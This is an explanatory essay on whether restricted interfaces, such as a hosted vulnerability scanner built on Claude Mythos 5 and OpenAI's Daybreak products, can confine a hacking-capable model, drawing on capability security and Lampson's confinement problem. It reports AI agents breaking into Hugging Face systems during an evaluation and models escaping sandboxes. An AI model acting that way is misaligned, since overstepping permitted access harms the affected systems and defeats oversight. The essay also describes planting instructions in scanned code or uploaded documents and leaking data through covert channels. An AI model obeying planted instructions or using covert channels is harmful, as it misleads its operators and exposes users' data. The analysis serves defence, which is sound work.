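# Can technical interface restrictions confine a powerful model to an approved task?

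## The question and the ideas it needs

A constrained interface is a product that runs an AI model for one defined task, returns only a defined kind of output, and doesn't let users write their own prompts. Since 2026, AI companies have used such products to give customers the results of models whose hacking skill they consider too dangerous to offer openly. A typical customer is a company that wants to find the security flaws in its own code before someone else does. The model best suited to finding these flaws could also write attacks that exploit them, so the company's staff never prompt it directly. They choose the code, a scanner runs the model on it, and they receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began using its Mythos 5 model for scans of this kind in August 2026.

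Can technical restrictions on an interface keep a powerful model, and the person using it, to the approved task? Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) gives the reasoning for such restrictions. A malicious user with direct access can try to steer a model toward harm, but if users can receive only specific outputs, such as a patch or an alert, "that risk is much lower". The announcement doesn't quantify the reduction or claim that the risk is zero.

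### Authority and knowledge

Two things could go wrong with the scanner. The model might act outside its job by opening files unrelated to the scan, sending the customer's code to a stranger, or attacking another machine. In security research, a program's authority means all the effects it can cause, directly or through other programs. One question is whether the system can limit the model's authority. But the model might also do only its job and still write a report that teaches the reader how to mount an attack. A separate question is whether the system can limit the knowledge the recipient gains.

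The knowledge question arises even when everything works as designed. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Use Claude Security*, each finding (the scanner's report of one flaw) has a "How the attack works" field that describes how an attacker would reach and exploit the flaw. Users can get this description without tricking the model or bypassing any restrictions. The field has a legitimate purpose, because it is hard for an engineer to judge how urgent a repair is without knowing how an attack would work.

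The distinction between information and access is older than AI products. *Paradigm Regained*, a paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro, states that "Data provides only information, not access." They point out that a program that can work out a number can have it, whether the number is 3 or somebody's private key, so the system has no permission it could withhold to prevent this. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) met the same limit when they built a permission layer for AI coding assistants. *Authority Is Not a String*, their paper on it, states explicitly that the layer does not keep secrets, because a permitted read followed by a permitted write can still move data.

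The private key also shows how the two questions are connected. Someone who learns a key can open whatever it locks, and someone who learns of an unpatched flaw in a popular program can do something similar to the machines that run it. This knowledge gives them authority, but later and on systems that the provider does not control, so confining the model more tightly would not prevent it.

### Models, agents and tools

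A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the provider's product around it, so a constrained interface restricts only people who lack the weights. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and described it as the same underlying model as the widely available Claude Fable 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas. The hacking ability is in the weights of both, and the safeguards that restrict it are outside the weights.

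On its own, a language model only writes text. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an agent as a language model combined with tools, credentials and an objective that it chooses how to pursue. A tool is an operation the agent can call, such as reading a file or running a command. As Bouras and colleagues describe the process, the model reads the text so far and proposes a tool call, giving the tool's name and arguments. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, carries out the call and adds the result to the text, which the model then reads again.

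This matters for the authority question because the harness, not the model, carries out the actions, so a check there can refuse a proposed action whatever reasoning led to it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, argue that many agents miss this opportunity because they combine choosing an action with determining whether it is authorised, two decisions that security systems normally keep separate. If the agent's credentials stay valid for a whole session, anyone who can influence its choices can use them.

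### Flaws, attacks and dual use

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker could use to cause harm. A patch changes the software to remove the flaw, and an exploit is a program or input that uses the flaw to carry out an attack. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. An N-day is a flaw that is already public or patched but still present on machines that nobody has updated.

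*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models handle security requests, follows one flaw from description to attack. The flaw is an old one in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. A security analysis explains that a function handles errors badly and may therefore write data outside the memory meant for it. A proof of concept supplies an input that makes PHP crash under a memory-checking tool, which shows that the flaw is real. The exploit gives an attacker a remote shell, which lets them run commands on the server. In practice, public collections often mix up the labels "proof of concept" and "exploit".

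Security work is dual use, meaning that the same help can serve defence and attack. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a request that grows in steps. Asking a model to check private Python code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. They rate a scan for common web vulnerabilities as a "minimal" contribution because it provides no exploitation details or code. If the request adds "write an exploit for them", the contribution becomes meaningful. If it also asks the model to search the internet for targets and run the exploit against them, the model is doing nearly the whole attack. By that reasoning, a finding that explains how the attack works probably ranks somewhat above a bare scan and well below a finished exploit.

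The wording of a request to scan code does not show whether the user owns the code or stole it. *Navigating Dual-Use*, by the security company Irregular, concludes that any policy of granting and refusing such requests will let some harm through and turn some honest users away. A constrained interface changes the problem because the provider fixes the request in advance and the user can vary only the material they submit.

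### Access, capabilities and information flow

Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine who may do what to which resource. Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permissions from its authority. In their example, Alice may read a certain file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text. Bob lacks permission to read the file, yet he has the authority to read it through Alice. An audit that listed only a scanner's own permissions would miss whatever other programs do on the scanner's behalf.

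Ordinary operating systems give a program all the rights of the user who starts it. A game of Solitaire, for example, needs only to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game, but it could also read the user's email. Rights that a program can use merely because of who started it are called ambient authority. The principle of least privilege is that a program should get only the rights its job requires.

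A capability is one way to grant rights this narrowly. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University defines it as "a communicable, unforgeable token of authority". The token identifies an object and grants the right to do particular things to it. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the term in 1966. In a banking example by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, an agent cannot create its own capabilities. To send money, it must first obtain one that lasts thirty seconds and covers a single call.

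AI researchers use "capability" in a different sense. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that a person or system can perform, and how competently. "Limiting a model's capabilities" could therefore mean training it to be worse at hacking or giving it fewer tokens. Using "ability" for what a model can do avoids this confusion and leaves "capability" for the token. The two vary independently. A model with great ability and no capabilities could write an exploit but would have no way to run it.

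Access control determines who can open a file, but someone who obtains the data legitimately can still pass it on as a copy, a summary or a hint. Information-flow control attaches labels to the data and blocks it from moving anywhere the labels don't allow. In 1973, Butler Lampson posed the related problem of confinement, which is how to keep a program from passing what it learns to anyone but its approved recipient. Confinement isn't enough for a vulnerability scanner, because the approved recipient may misuse the findings.

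### Who might do wrong

The provider trains the model, keeps the weights and decides which tasks and outputs to allow. It might define the task too broadly or include more in the output than the customer needs. Often a different company builds the product. Anthropic, for example, also works with partners who put Mythos 5 into their own security tools. A builder might give the agent far more access than the job requires, pass the model's raw text to the customer, or leave open a field through which users can steer the model. Even Claude Security lets customers edit a description of the threats they face, which affects what the scanner flags.

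When two companies are involved, each may assume that the other has confined the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever controls the product surface responsible for isolating a running agent. If the model provider sells the product itself, the provider is responsible. If another company deploys the agent, that company must set the agent's scope and keep it from running with excessive access to the host machine, while the cloud platform supplies the isolated environment.

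An approved user can misuse the model without making it misbehave. Anthropic lets customers scan only code that they or their company own and have the rights to scan, and it excludes outside open-source projects. But a dishonest customer, or a thief who has taken over an honest customer's account, could submit a stolen program or a library that thousands of other companies rely on, and keep the findings.

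An outsider with no account attacks through the data the system reads. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text where an AI system will read it, and the system follows the text as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it for interview. He explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data and only predicts the next token. Database software does have this distinction, and programmers can use it to ensure that a customer's input never runs as a command. He therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after Norm Hardy's confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its own rights on their behalf.

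The data a code scanner reads is code, and many people may have written parts of it. Bouras and colleagues list project documentation, comments in source files and the output of test programs among the places where an attacker can plant instructions. In their opening example, a malicious test prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed, with an instruction to replace it. The new key belongs to the attacker, and an agent that can edit the source code may well install it.

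The model itself may also exceed its task without being asked to. Saebo and colleagues cite a July 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation and with no human directing them. Developers now measure this tendency. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that in controlled tests the newer model was less inclined to break out of sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run it. A designer who wants firm limits cannot rely on a reduced tendency to escape, so Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao treat every action the model proposes as an untrusted request.

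### What would count as success

A restriction can be called successful if it guarantees that an attacker can't get around it, makes getting around it harder, or delays the attacker. Much of the disagreement about these products comes from people meaning different things by success.

A guarantee means that a certain effect cannot occur, whatever the model or the attacker tries, as long as stated assumptions hold. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao claim their system guarantees that a proposed effect reaches a tool only if it satisfies the configured policy. They assume that the attacker cannot forge signatures or get around the checkpoint, and that the policy is correct. If the policy permits too much, harm can occur even though the guarantee holds. Bouras and colleagues similarly warn that, under their own guarantee, an allowed command may run hostile code from the project. A guarantee about authority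 is therefore useful only to the extent that the policy correctly separates permitted effects from forbidden ones. Guarantees about knowledge are harder to achieve, because a finding must reveal something about the flaw, and so carry some risk, to help the person who has to fix it.

An attack that is made harder remains possible but takes more skill, time or money. Anthropic's claim of "much lower" risk is of this type. To measure the difficulty, Saebo and colleagues had security experts rate, on a scale from one to four, how much work remains to turn a model's answer into an attack. At level one, the answer shows only that the flaw exists and that an attacker can reach it. At level two, it gives the attacker some control, but not enough to achieve the goal. At level three, it provides a strong, reusable building block for an attack. At level four, it does the damage directly or after a trivial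 substitution. A restriction that kept answers at level one would leave most of the work to the attacker. How much protection that gives depends on whether the attacker is an expert or has another AI model to do the remaining work.

Delay is the most modest aim. The provider accepts that attackers will eventually get models of similar ability and tries to give defenders a head start. Anthropic describes its earlier, restricted release of Mythos Preview to selected organisations as providing "a window of time" for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. This head start helps only if people install the patches before attackers get similar models, and it can be short. Saebo and colleagues note that soon after the restricted release, OpenAI made GPT-5.5, whose hacking ability was comparable to or slightly better than Mythos Preview's, accessible through its chat and agent products.

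## How restricted products give access to a dangerous model

In April 2026, Anthropic began a restricted release of Mythos Preview, called Project Glasswing, to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. About 40 organisations were getting access that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Many companies outside the group also had code to protect, and Anthropic looked for ways to help them without also helping attackers.

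Anthropic first offered access through Claude Fable 5, the version of the Mythos 5 model whose safeguards block dual-use cyber work. Such safeguards include classifiers, programs that judge whether a request or an answer belongs to a forbidden category. They can also stop honest defenders whose work looks like an attack. On 21 August 2026, Anthropic announced two more routes to the Mythos models. One is a set of products, including Anthropic's own scanner, Claude Security, that run Mythos 5 in the background and restrict the task it is used for. The other is direct access for security professionals vetted through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which mainly restricts who may use the model.

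### A scan from start to finish

Claude Security is in beta for customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. A customer first creates a project and connects up to eight repositories, which hold a program's source code and its history. If the code is on GitHub, an owner installs Anthropic's GitHub app and chooses which repositories it can access. For code hosted elsewhere, the customer enters the repository's address and an access token that grants read access.

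Claude then reads the code and writes a threat model, a document describing how the software is deployed, who can reach it and which risks the company has accepted. The customer's team can correct the threat model and add other documents, such as architecture descriptions. Anthropic says Claude uses this material to decide which problems to flag and how severe to rate them. The first scan takes several minutes to several hours. After that, Claude checks regularly for new code and scans the changes.

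A Mythos model does the scanning, though other models may handle simple jobs such as listing the files in a directory. Claude reviews each finding in several stages to weed out false alarms before the customer sees it. Two scans of the same code can give different results because the agent adapts its analysis each time. The product fixes the task and the form of the answer, but the model chooses most of the steps in between.

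Each finding has a title, a severity rating, a category, a location by file and line, and advice on fixing the flaw. The field "What Claude found" describes the flaw and may include a diagram of the attack path. Another field is called "How the attack works", and a third, "Why Claude believes it", covers the exploit scenario, the conditions an attacker would need and the damage that would follow. An evidence field lists the lines of code that support the finding.

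To repair a flaw, the user clicks "Fix", which opens a session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This session uses the models the customer's organisation already has in Claude Code. Anthropic says the scan "does not extend Mythos access to other surfaces". Customers without Claude Code in the cloud instead copy a prompt into their own installation. Anthropic requires a person to review and approve every patch before anyone implements it. When the affected code changes, Claude checks it again and marks the finding as fixed if the repair worked.

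Handing the repair to another model lets engineers discuss a patch freely without talking to Mythos. But the patching model starts with Mythos's finding, which includes the location of a flaw and an account of how to attack it. It might not have worked these out alone. Customers can also export findings through a programming interface (API) and give them to any model.

### Can a user prompt the scanner?

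Anthropic's announcement gives the example of a partner's tool that returns a list of suggested patches. Mythos would generate the list, Anthropic writes, but "the user would not have a way to prompt the model" to develop an exploit. Anthropic similarly says that Claude Security gives customers detailed findings instead of raw outputs and does not expose the model.

Taken literally, the claim fits the documentation, which shows no place where a user could type a request to the scanning model. Each project has a chat, but the customer's team picks the chat model from those the organisation already allows. Someone who asks the chat for an exploit is therefore asking a model they could already use, with its usual safeguards.

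But a language model responds to all the text it reads, and users supply nearly all the text the scanner reads. They choose the code, including its comments, and they can edit the threat model and upload documents. They can also influence the scan indirectly through the chat, because Anthropic advises users to explain there why a finding is wrong and ask the chat to update the threat model. Text from an open conversation can then become part of the threat model, which guides the Mythos scan.

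These inputs are useful because the severity of a flaw often depends on facts outside the code. A flaw in a program that only three employees can reach matters less than the same flaw on a public website. But a dishonest customer could upload an "architecture document" with instructions to include working attack code in every finding. An outsider who had managed to add text to the code could insert the same instructions, and a scanner that followed them would be a confused deputy.

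Neither the announcement nor the product documentation reports a test of whether Mythos would follow such an instruction. Anthropic states that it and its partners have "abuse prevention measures" to verify that the model stays within its intended scope, but the announcement doesn't describe them. Without those details, the claim supports only the conclusion that the product gives users no direct way to instruct Mythos. Users might still influence what it writes.

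A finding's severity rating, like its description of the attack, could help an attacker. Anthropic reserves "Critical" for flaws that let an attacker both read and change data, and that anyone can exploit over the network with no login, no action by a victim and no special conditions. Defenders use this rating to prioritize repairs, but a thief with a stolen codebase could also use it to choose which flaws to exploit first.

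The restriction still deprives an attacker of valuable help from the model. Someone with direct access could ask the model to turn the description into code, explain why the code failed, adapt it to another version of the software, and plan the next stage of the intrusion. A user of the scanner gets one report per flaw and has to do this work alone or with a different model.

Findings can also reach people who have no access to the code. A project can be shared with a whole organisation, and software can send each new finding to a messaging tool such as Slack. If a project's owner leaves the company, the new owner can see its findings "even for repositories they can't access on GitHub". A company might therefore protect the list of weaknesses in its code less well than the code itself, unless it manages permissions for the two together.

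### Who owns the code?

The terms of use allow customers to scan only their own code, but the technical checks that Anthropic describes test whether customers have access to the code, not whether they own it. On GitHub, someone with authority over the repositories has to grant Anthropic's app access to them. On other hosts, scanning requires a working access token. In October 2026, Anthropic also described a check that each user's GitHub account belonged to the GitHub organisation that installed the app.

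These checks would stop an employee of one company from scanning another company's private repository, but probably not anyone who already had a copy of the code. A user can copy an open-source project into a GitHub organisation that they control, and a thief can do the same with stolen code. In either case, the repository's owner would have granted the app access. Anthropic also accepts code from Git servers that customers run themselves. Its product documentation doesn't describe any check that the customer owns the code.

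Such a check would be hard to build. Most commercial software contains open-source libraries, so finding someone else's code in a repository proves little. Anthropic could compare whole repositories with well-known public projects and question any near-copies. That might catch a customer looking for flaws in a popular library, but it would miss stolen private code, which has no public original for comparison.

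The contract has some force because only organisations on the Enterprise plan can use the scanner, which gives Anthropic a paying customer to hold responsible. Anthropic doesn't offer zero data retention (under which it would keep none of the customer's data) for Claude Security, and it may retain data to deal with violations of its usage policy. The retained data could help an investigation after a suspicious scan, but by then the customer would already have the findings.

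The ownership rule matters more because Anthropic relies on the narrow interface instead of vetting these customers the way it vets people who use Mythos directly. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Security*, customers can run Mythos scans without Cyber Verification Program access.

Anthropic also publishes a Claude Security plugin, which runs inside Claude Code on the user's own machine. Its listing, *Claude Security*, describes scans "against any repository you can clone", meaning any repository the user can copy. This version has the loosest limit on what people can scan, but it doesn't include access to Mythos. The plugin uses the models available in the user's Claude Code account, and Anthropic restricts Mythos-powered scans to the hosted app.

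### Vetting the user through the Cyber Verification Program

Some security work requires a conversation with the model. A penetration tester, hired by a company to attack its systems and report the weaknesses, may need to write an exploit and revise it until it works. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes how such people can get direct access. Since October 2026 the programme has had three tiers, which all include Mythos models but differ in which cyber safeguards Anthropic relaxes.

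Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking reported vulnerabilities. Both individuals and organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 approved users, and they must provide evidence such as a testing accreditation or staff certifications. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

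Red Team Access permits users to ask Mythos for an exploit, which the scanner's interface is meant to prevent. Anthropic evidently considers this risk acceptable when it knows who is asking and why. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which make a system unavailable to its users), physical damage and any request with a stated malicious purpose, among other things.

Anthropic enforces parts of the programme through software. For example, if an organisation that uses the API exceeds its limit on approved users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. For other conditions, Anthropic relies on organisations' own attestations, such as those from applicants for Red Team Access that they run background checks and control their outbound network traffic.

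The programme also relies on monitoring approved users. By default, Anthropic keeps their data and has people review the safety flags that its automated systems raise. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support this human review, so Anthropic limits the programme there to organisations with an exemption from data retention. The exemption lets an organisation use the programme internally without Anthropic keeping its data.

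Approval normally covers only an organisation's own security work. A company that wants to serve customers must apply again for each service or product, and Anthropic sorts these into three classes:

- In a managed service, the company's staff run the model on a customer's behalf. The customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output.
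- In a constrained product, customers use software built for defensive work but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these products only under Defense Access, and only with data retention.
- An unconstrained product is any other product for customers, such as one that lets them prompt the model. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for this class.

A managed service puts a person between the model and the customer. That person could remove attack detail the customer doesn't need from a report, although the published rules don't tell reviewers to look for it. A constrained product has only software between the model and the customer, so its limits depend on how well the company built that software.

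Anthropic asks applicants in the constrained class to describe what the product does, who uses it and how customers interact with it. A company officer must sign off, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. Anthropic doesn't mention testing the product or inspecting its code, so it might not notice a text field through which customers could steer the model.

The restriction to Defense Access provides some protection against this mistake. Exploit development belongs to Red Team Access, so a customer who slipped an instruction past the builder's interface would still face Anthropic's classifiers for the lower tier. This makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it entirely, because classifiers make mistakes. Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers may block work their tier permits, and the classifiers can also allow work that the tier prohibits.

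### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began by vetting people instead of narrowing the task, because the wording of a request can be ambiguous. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of such a request and describes an "identity and trust-based framework". In April, Axios contrasted OpenAI's plan to give verified defenders wide access with the much smaller group that Anthropic had given access to Mythos Preview.

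Trusted Access is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products. It has two tiers, which OpenAI introduced in August 2026. At launch, Daybreak Blue removed the system-level safeguards that screen requests to OpenAI's general-purpose models, and Daybreak Red gave access to models trained specifically for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test comparing how often models in different tiers complete advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits into one attack. The general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

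Removing the outer safeguards hardly changed the result, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself refused nearly all of these requests. Training a model to refuse less made a large difference. Refusals block very little of this work for an approved Red user, so protection against misuse has to come mostly from OpenAI's choice of whom to approve, from account security and from monitoring.

By late November 2026, OpenAI had made access depend on the model as well as the tier. Its newest general-purpose models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards for Blue users and have relaxed safeguards only for Red users. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval on top of Red, and organisations using it through the API must also send their requests from approved network addresses. Approval relaxes safeguards only for requests with Daybreak turned on.

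Individuals can apply for Blue but not Red. They must be at least 18, verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI also forbids them to resell their access or build it into products for customers. Within those limits, they write their own prompts.

Identity checks can fail too. OpenAI reported fixing a technical fault in its verification process and removing access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It accepted responsibility and asked the account holders to reapply. In its notice, OpenAI didn't explain the fault or say how many accounts were affected, so we can't tell whether anyone unsuitable had gained access. But the case shows that a system that relies on vetting needs a way to find and reverse wrong approvals.

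OpenAI has since added products that narrow the task. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles* (2026) describes two presented on 12 November. Daybreak Defense Factory analyses vulnerabilities and prepares patches for developers to examine. Daybreak Red Team, which is separate from the Red access tier, uses several agents to test web applications. One agent coordinates the work, some look for attack paths and check whether flaws are exploitable, and others review the results. The tests run in isolated environments, and a component called Guardian checks that the agents stay within their permitted scope. OpenAI offers Daybreak Red Team only to selected customers and has a waiting list.

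OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training can make overstepping less likely but, unlike an isolated environment, cannot block it. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* offers a partner route for firms that want to serve their own customers, and OpenAI's engineers help them with safeguards and controls.

Anthropic and OpenAI both combine vetting with task-specific products, and they differ mainly in emphasis. Anthropic lets Enterprise customers receive the results of Mythos scans without joining its vetting programme. OpenAI's Trusted Access exists mainly to let approved people prompt its models with fewer refusals.

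### What enforces each restriction

Code can make an action unavailable before anyone attempts it. A classifier can also block misuse in advance, but it relies on an uncertain interpretation of each request. Identity checks control who gets access, but not what approved users later request. Contracts and logs help deter and investigate misuse, but they usually take effect only once harm is already possible. In the products described here, code mostly enforces limits that software can check, such as which model runs and which repository it can read. The rules about ownership and permission, which distinguish a defender from an attacker, depend largely on contracts.

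| Access route | Restriction | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | No dual-use cyber work | Classifiers and other safeguards |
| Claude Security | Users cannot prompt the Mythos scanner directly | Code, although users supply text that the scanner reads |
| Claude Security | Users receive findings, not raw output | Code, although the findings describe attacks |
| Claude Security | Scans do not give users Mythos for patching | Code that offers only the models the organisation already has |
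| Claude Security | The scanner reads only repositories the customer has opened to it | Code, through app permissions or an access token |
| Claude Security | Customers scan only code they own | Contract; the documentation describes no technical check |
| Claude Security | A person approves every patch | Human review by the customer |
| Cyber Verification Program | Only approved applicants get relaxed safeguards | Identity check, plus evidence of security work for the higher tiers |
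| Cyber Verification Program | Users stay within their tier | Classifiers, logging and human review of safety flags, with exemptions from data retention |
| Cyber Verification Program | Higher tiers have a limited number of users | Code |
| Managed service | Customers receive only finished work | Human review by the service's staff, and contract |
| Constrained product | Customers cannot direct the model | The builder's code, Anthropic's approval process and contract |
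| OpenAI Trusted Access | Only approved users get reduced refusals | Identity check and code; individuals also need a hardware key |
| OpenAI Trusted Access | Users test only systems they own or may test | Contract, with monitoring and remaining safety blocks |
| OpenAI Trusted Access | No resale or use in products for customers | Contract |
| Daybreak Red Team | Agents stay within the permitted scope | Code, through isolated environments, and checks by Guardian |

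## What capability security can prove about an agent's authority

Code enforces some of the limits on a constrained product, such as which repositories a scanner can read. Such a limit is most useful if it holds no matter what the restricted program tries to do. Computer scientists began working on such limits more than fifty years ago, when people who shared a large computer wanted to run programs that they hadn't written and couldn't fully trust. The operator of an AI agent is in much the same position, because nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will behave.

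### Lampson's borrowed program

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a service, a program that someone else owns. Even if the system stops the service from accessing any other data, the service may still do the job badly or pass the customer's data to its owner. The customer can use wrong answers as evidence to ask for compensation, but will usually see no sign of a leak. The confinement problem is how to prevent such leaks by any program, including one written to escape.

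Some of the leaks he listed are obvious. The service could store the data until the service's owner next calls it, write the data to one of the owner's files, or send a message to the owner's program. Less obviously, it could encode data in the bill, because the owner has to receive a copy. A strict format for bills would limit this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question.

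A service can leak data through a file that it is only allowed to read. Some systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another has it open for reading. The service opens the file to signal a one and closes it to signal a zero. The owner's program then tries to open the same file for writing, which fails if the bit is one and succeeds if it is zero. Two more files, used in the same way, signal when a bit is ready and when it has been received, so the service can send a stream of bits. In Lampson's last example, the service varies how heavily it uses the processor and the disk, and the owner's program measures the resulting changes in the machine's speed. The signal is noisy, but a suitable code gets the message through as long as the service affects performance at all.

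Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate and covert channels. A storage channel is anything the operating system maintains that the service can write and an outsider can read. He counted the open-file trick as one. A legitimate channel, such as the bill, is part of the service's normal business. A covert channel, such as the load on the machine, carries information though it wasn't designed to.

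To close these leaks, Lampson first required that a confined program keep nothing from one call to the next. If it also calls no other program, it cannot leak, but Lampson considered this total isolation impractical because even opening a file is a call to the operating system. His looser transitivity rule lets a confined program call programs that the customer trusts, and requires any other program it calls to run under the same confinement. For legitimate and covert channels he added masking, in which the customer determines what goes into them. For example, a customer can calculate the bill in advance from published specifications, and the service can reject the job if it disagrees. The operating system must then make the service's visible behaviour match what the customer specified, perhaps by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk accesses.

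Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. According to the summary of Steven Lipner's 1975 paper in Purdue University's lecture notes *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, a system can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of speed, but closing covert channels slows it unreasonably and may be impossible when programs share hardware. One remedy would be to show each program a clock that depends only on its own activity, but the people using the programs can still judge time without the machine.

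A hosted code scanner is a service in Lampson's sense, and the customer's source code is the private data. Claude Security doesn't follow the rule about memory, because it keeps a threat model between scans and Anthropic may retain customer data. Customers therefore have to trust Anthropic with their code, though confinement could still keep the code from anyone else.

### Hardy's compiler

A program can also do harm without leaking anything, by using its own rights for the wrong person. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true" story about this from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and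 saved them in SYSX, in a file named STAT. For this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file named BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked the licence and opened BILL for the compiler, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

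A permission check on the compiler could not have prevented this, because the compiler had permission to write to BILL. Hardy also considered having the compiler check the file name. Refusing to write to other directories would block users who had good reasons to save output elsewhere. Refusing to write to anything in SYSX might block users with legitimate access to files there. Refusing to write only to BILL would not protect the other sensitive files in SYSX, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

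Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the rights of the user who ran it, as well as the licence from Tymshare. It should have used the user's rights to save debugging output, but it had no way to specify this to the operating system. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, which Hardy called switching hats. Some programs soon turned out to need more than two hats, and some of the rights had nothing to do with files.

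In a capability system, the compiler holds a capability for STAT, and the user supplies another for the debugging file. The compiler writes each kind of output through the capability meant for it and never looks up a file name. A user who has no access to BILL can't give the compiler a capability for it, and knowing the file's name doesn't help.

A program with several capabilities can still mix them up. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares capabilities to keys on a ring. A program that tries every key until one opens the door is again vulnerable to confused deputy attacks, because it no longer tracks what each key is for. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, gave the first formal definition of freedom from such attacks for programs, and in their model capabilities alone do not guarantee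 it. A language model is badly suited to tracking whose authority it is using, for the same reason that it is vulnerable to prompt injection. The harness can do this instead, for example by sending findings only to the destination that came with the scan request.

### How capabilities confine a program

In an object-capability system, a program can affect another only by sending it a message, which requires a capability for that program. Programs cannot forge capabilities. For a program, Alice, to give another program, Bob, access to a third, Carol, Alice needs capabilities for both Bob and Carol, because it must send Bob the capability for Carol in a message. If no chain of capabilities leads from a group of programs to Bob, they cannot give Bob access to anything, even if they cooperate. Miller and Shapiro sum this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". An engineer can therefore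 check confinement by tracing connections, without predicting what the program will do.

The program also has to start out confined. Miller and Shapiro compare this to buying a pocket calculator from an untrusted manufacturer. The buyer can safely type in financial data because no wires leave the box. In the software version, the manufacturer supplies only code, and the customer starts the program and provides every capability it will have. If the manufacturer instead runs the calculator on its own website, the customer can't tell what else it is connected to. Claude Security works like the website, so Anthropic can confine the scanner but its customers cannot.

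A confined program often needs to read things it must not change, and simple read-only access isn't always enough to prevent changes. If a folder contains a capability for writing to a file, a program that can read the folder could take that capability and use it. EROS, an operating system that Shapiro and colleagues built around capabilities, has "weak" capabilities to prevent this. According to the University of New South Wales course notes for *Advanced Operating Systems* (2002), any capability that a program fetches through a weak one also becomes read-only and weak. A weak capability for a repository would let a scanner read everything in it without being able to change anything.

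Nobody can remove a capability from a program that holds it. To be able to withdraw Bob's access to Carol later, Alice can give him a capability for a forwarder instead of one for Carol. The forwarder is a small program that passes messages on to Carol, and Alice keeps a switch that turns it off. Once she turns it off, Bob's capability and any copies he has passed on no longer reach Carol. David Redell described this method in 1974.

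These rules could leave a scanning agent with very little authority to misuse. Suppose it holds a weak capability for one repository and a capability for adding to one report. An attacker uses a hidden comment in the code to instruct the agent to send the code to an outside address. The model may well propose this action, but the harness has no network capability to carry it out. However, the agent can also act through its tools, so if it can run the project's tests and those tests can reach the network, the agent can reach it too.

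### Boebert's attack and the reply

Many researchers believed that capability systems could not confine programs. They often cited a 1984 paper by W. E. Boebert about a military rule called the star property, which forbids programs that handle secrets from writing to less secret places. In Boebert's example, Alice works at a low level of secrecy and Bob at a high one. Alice may write to low memory, and Bob may read it. Alice stores her capability for writing to low memory in that same memory. Bob reads the capability and can then use it to copy secrets into low memory, where Alice can see them.

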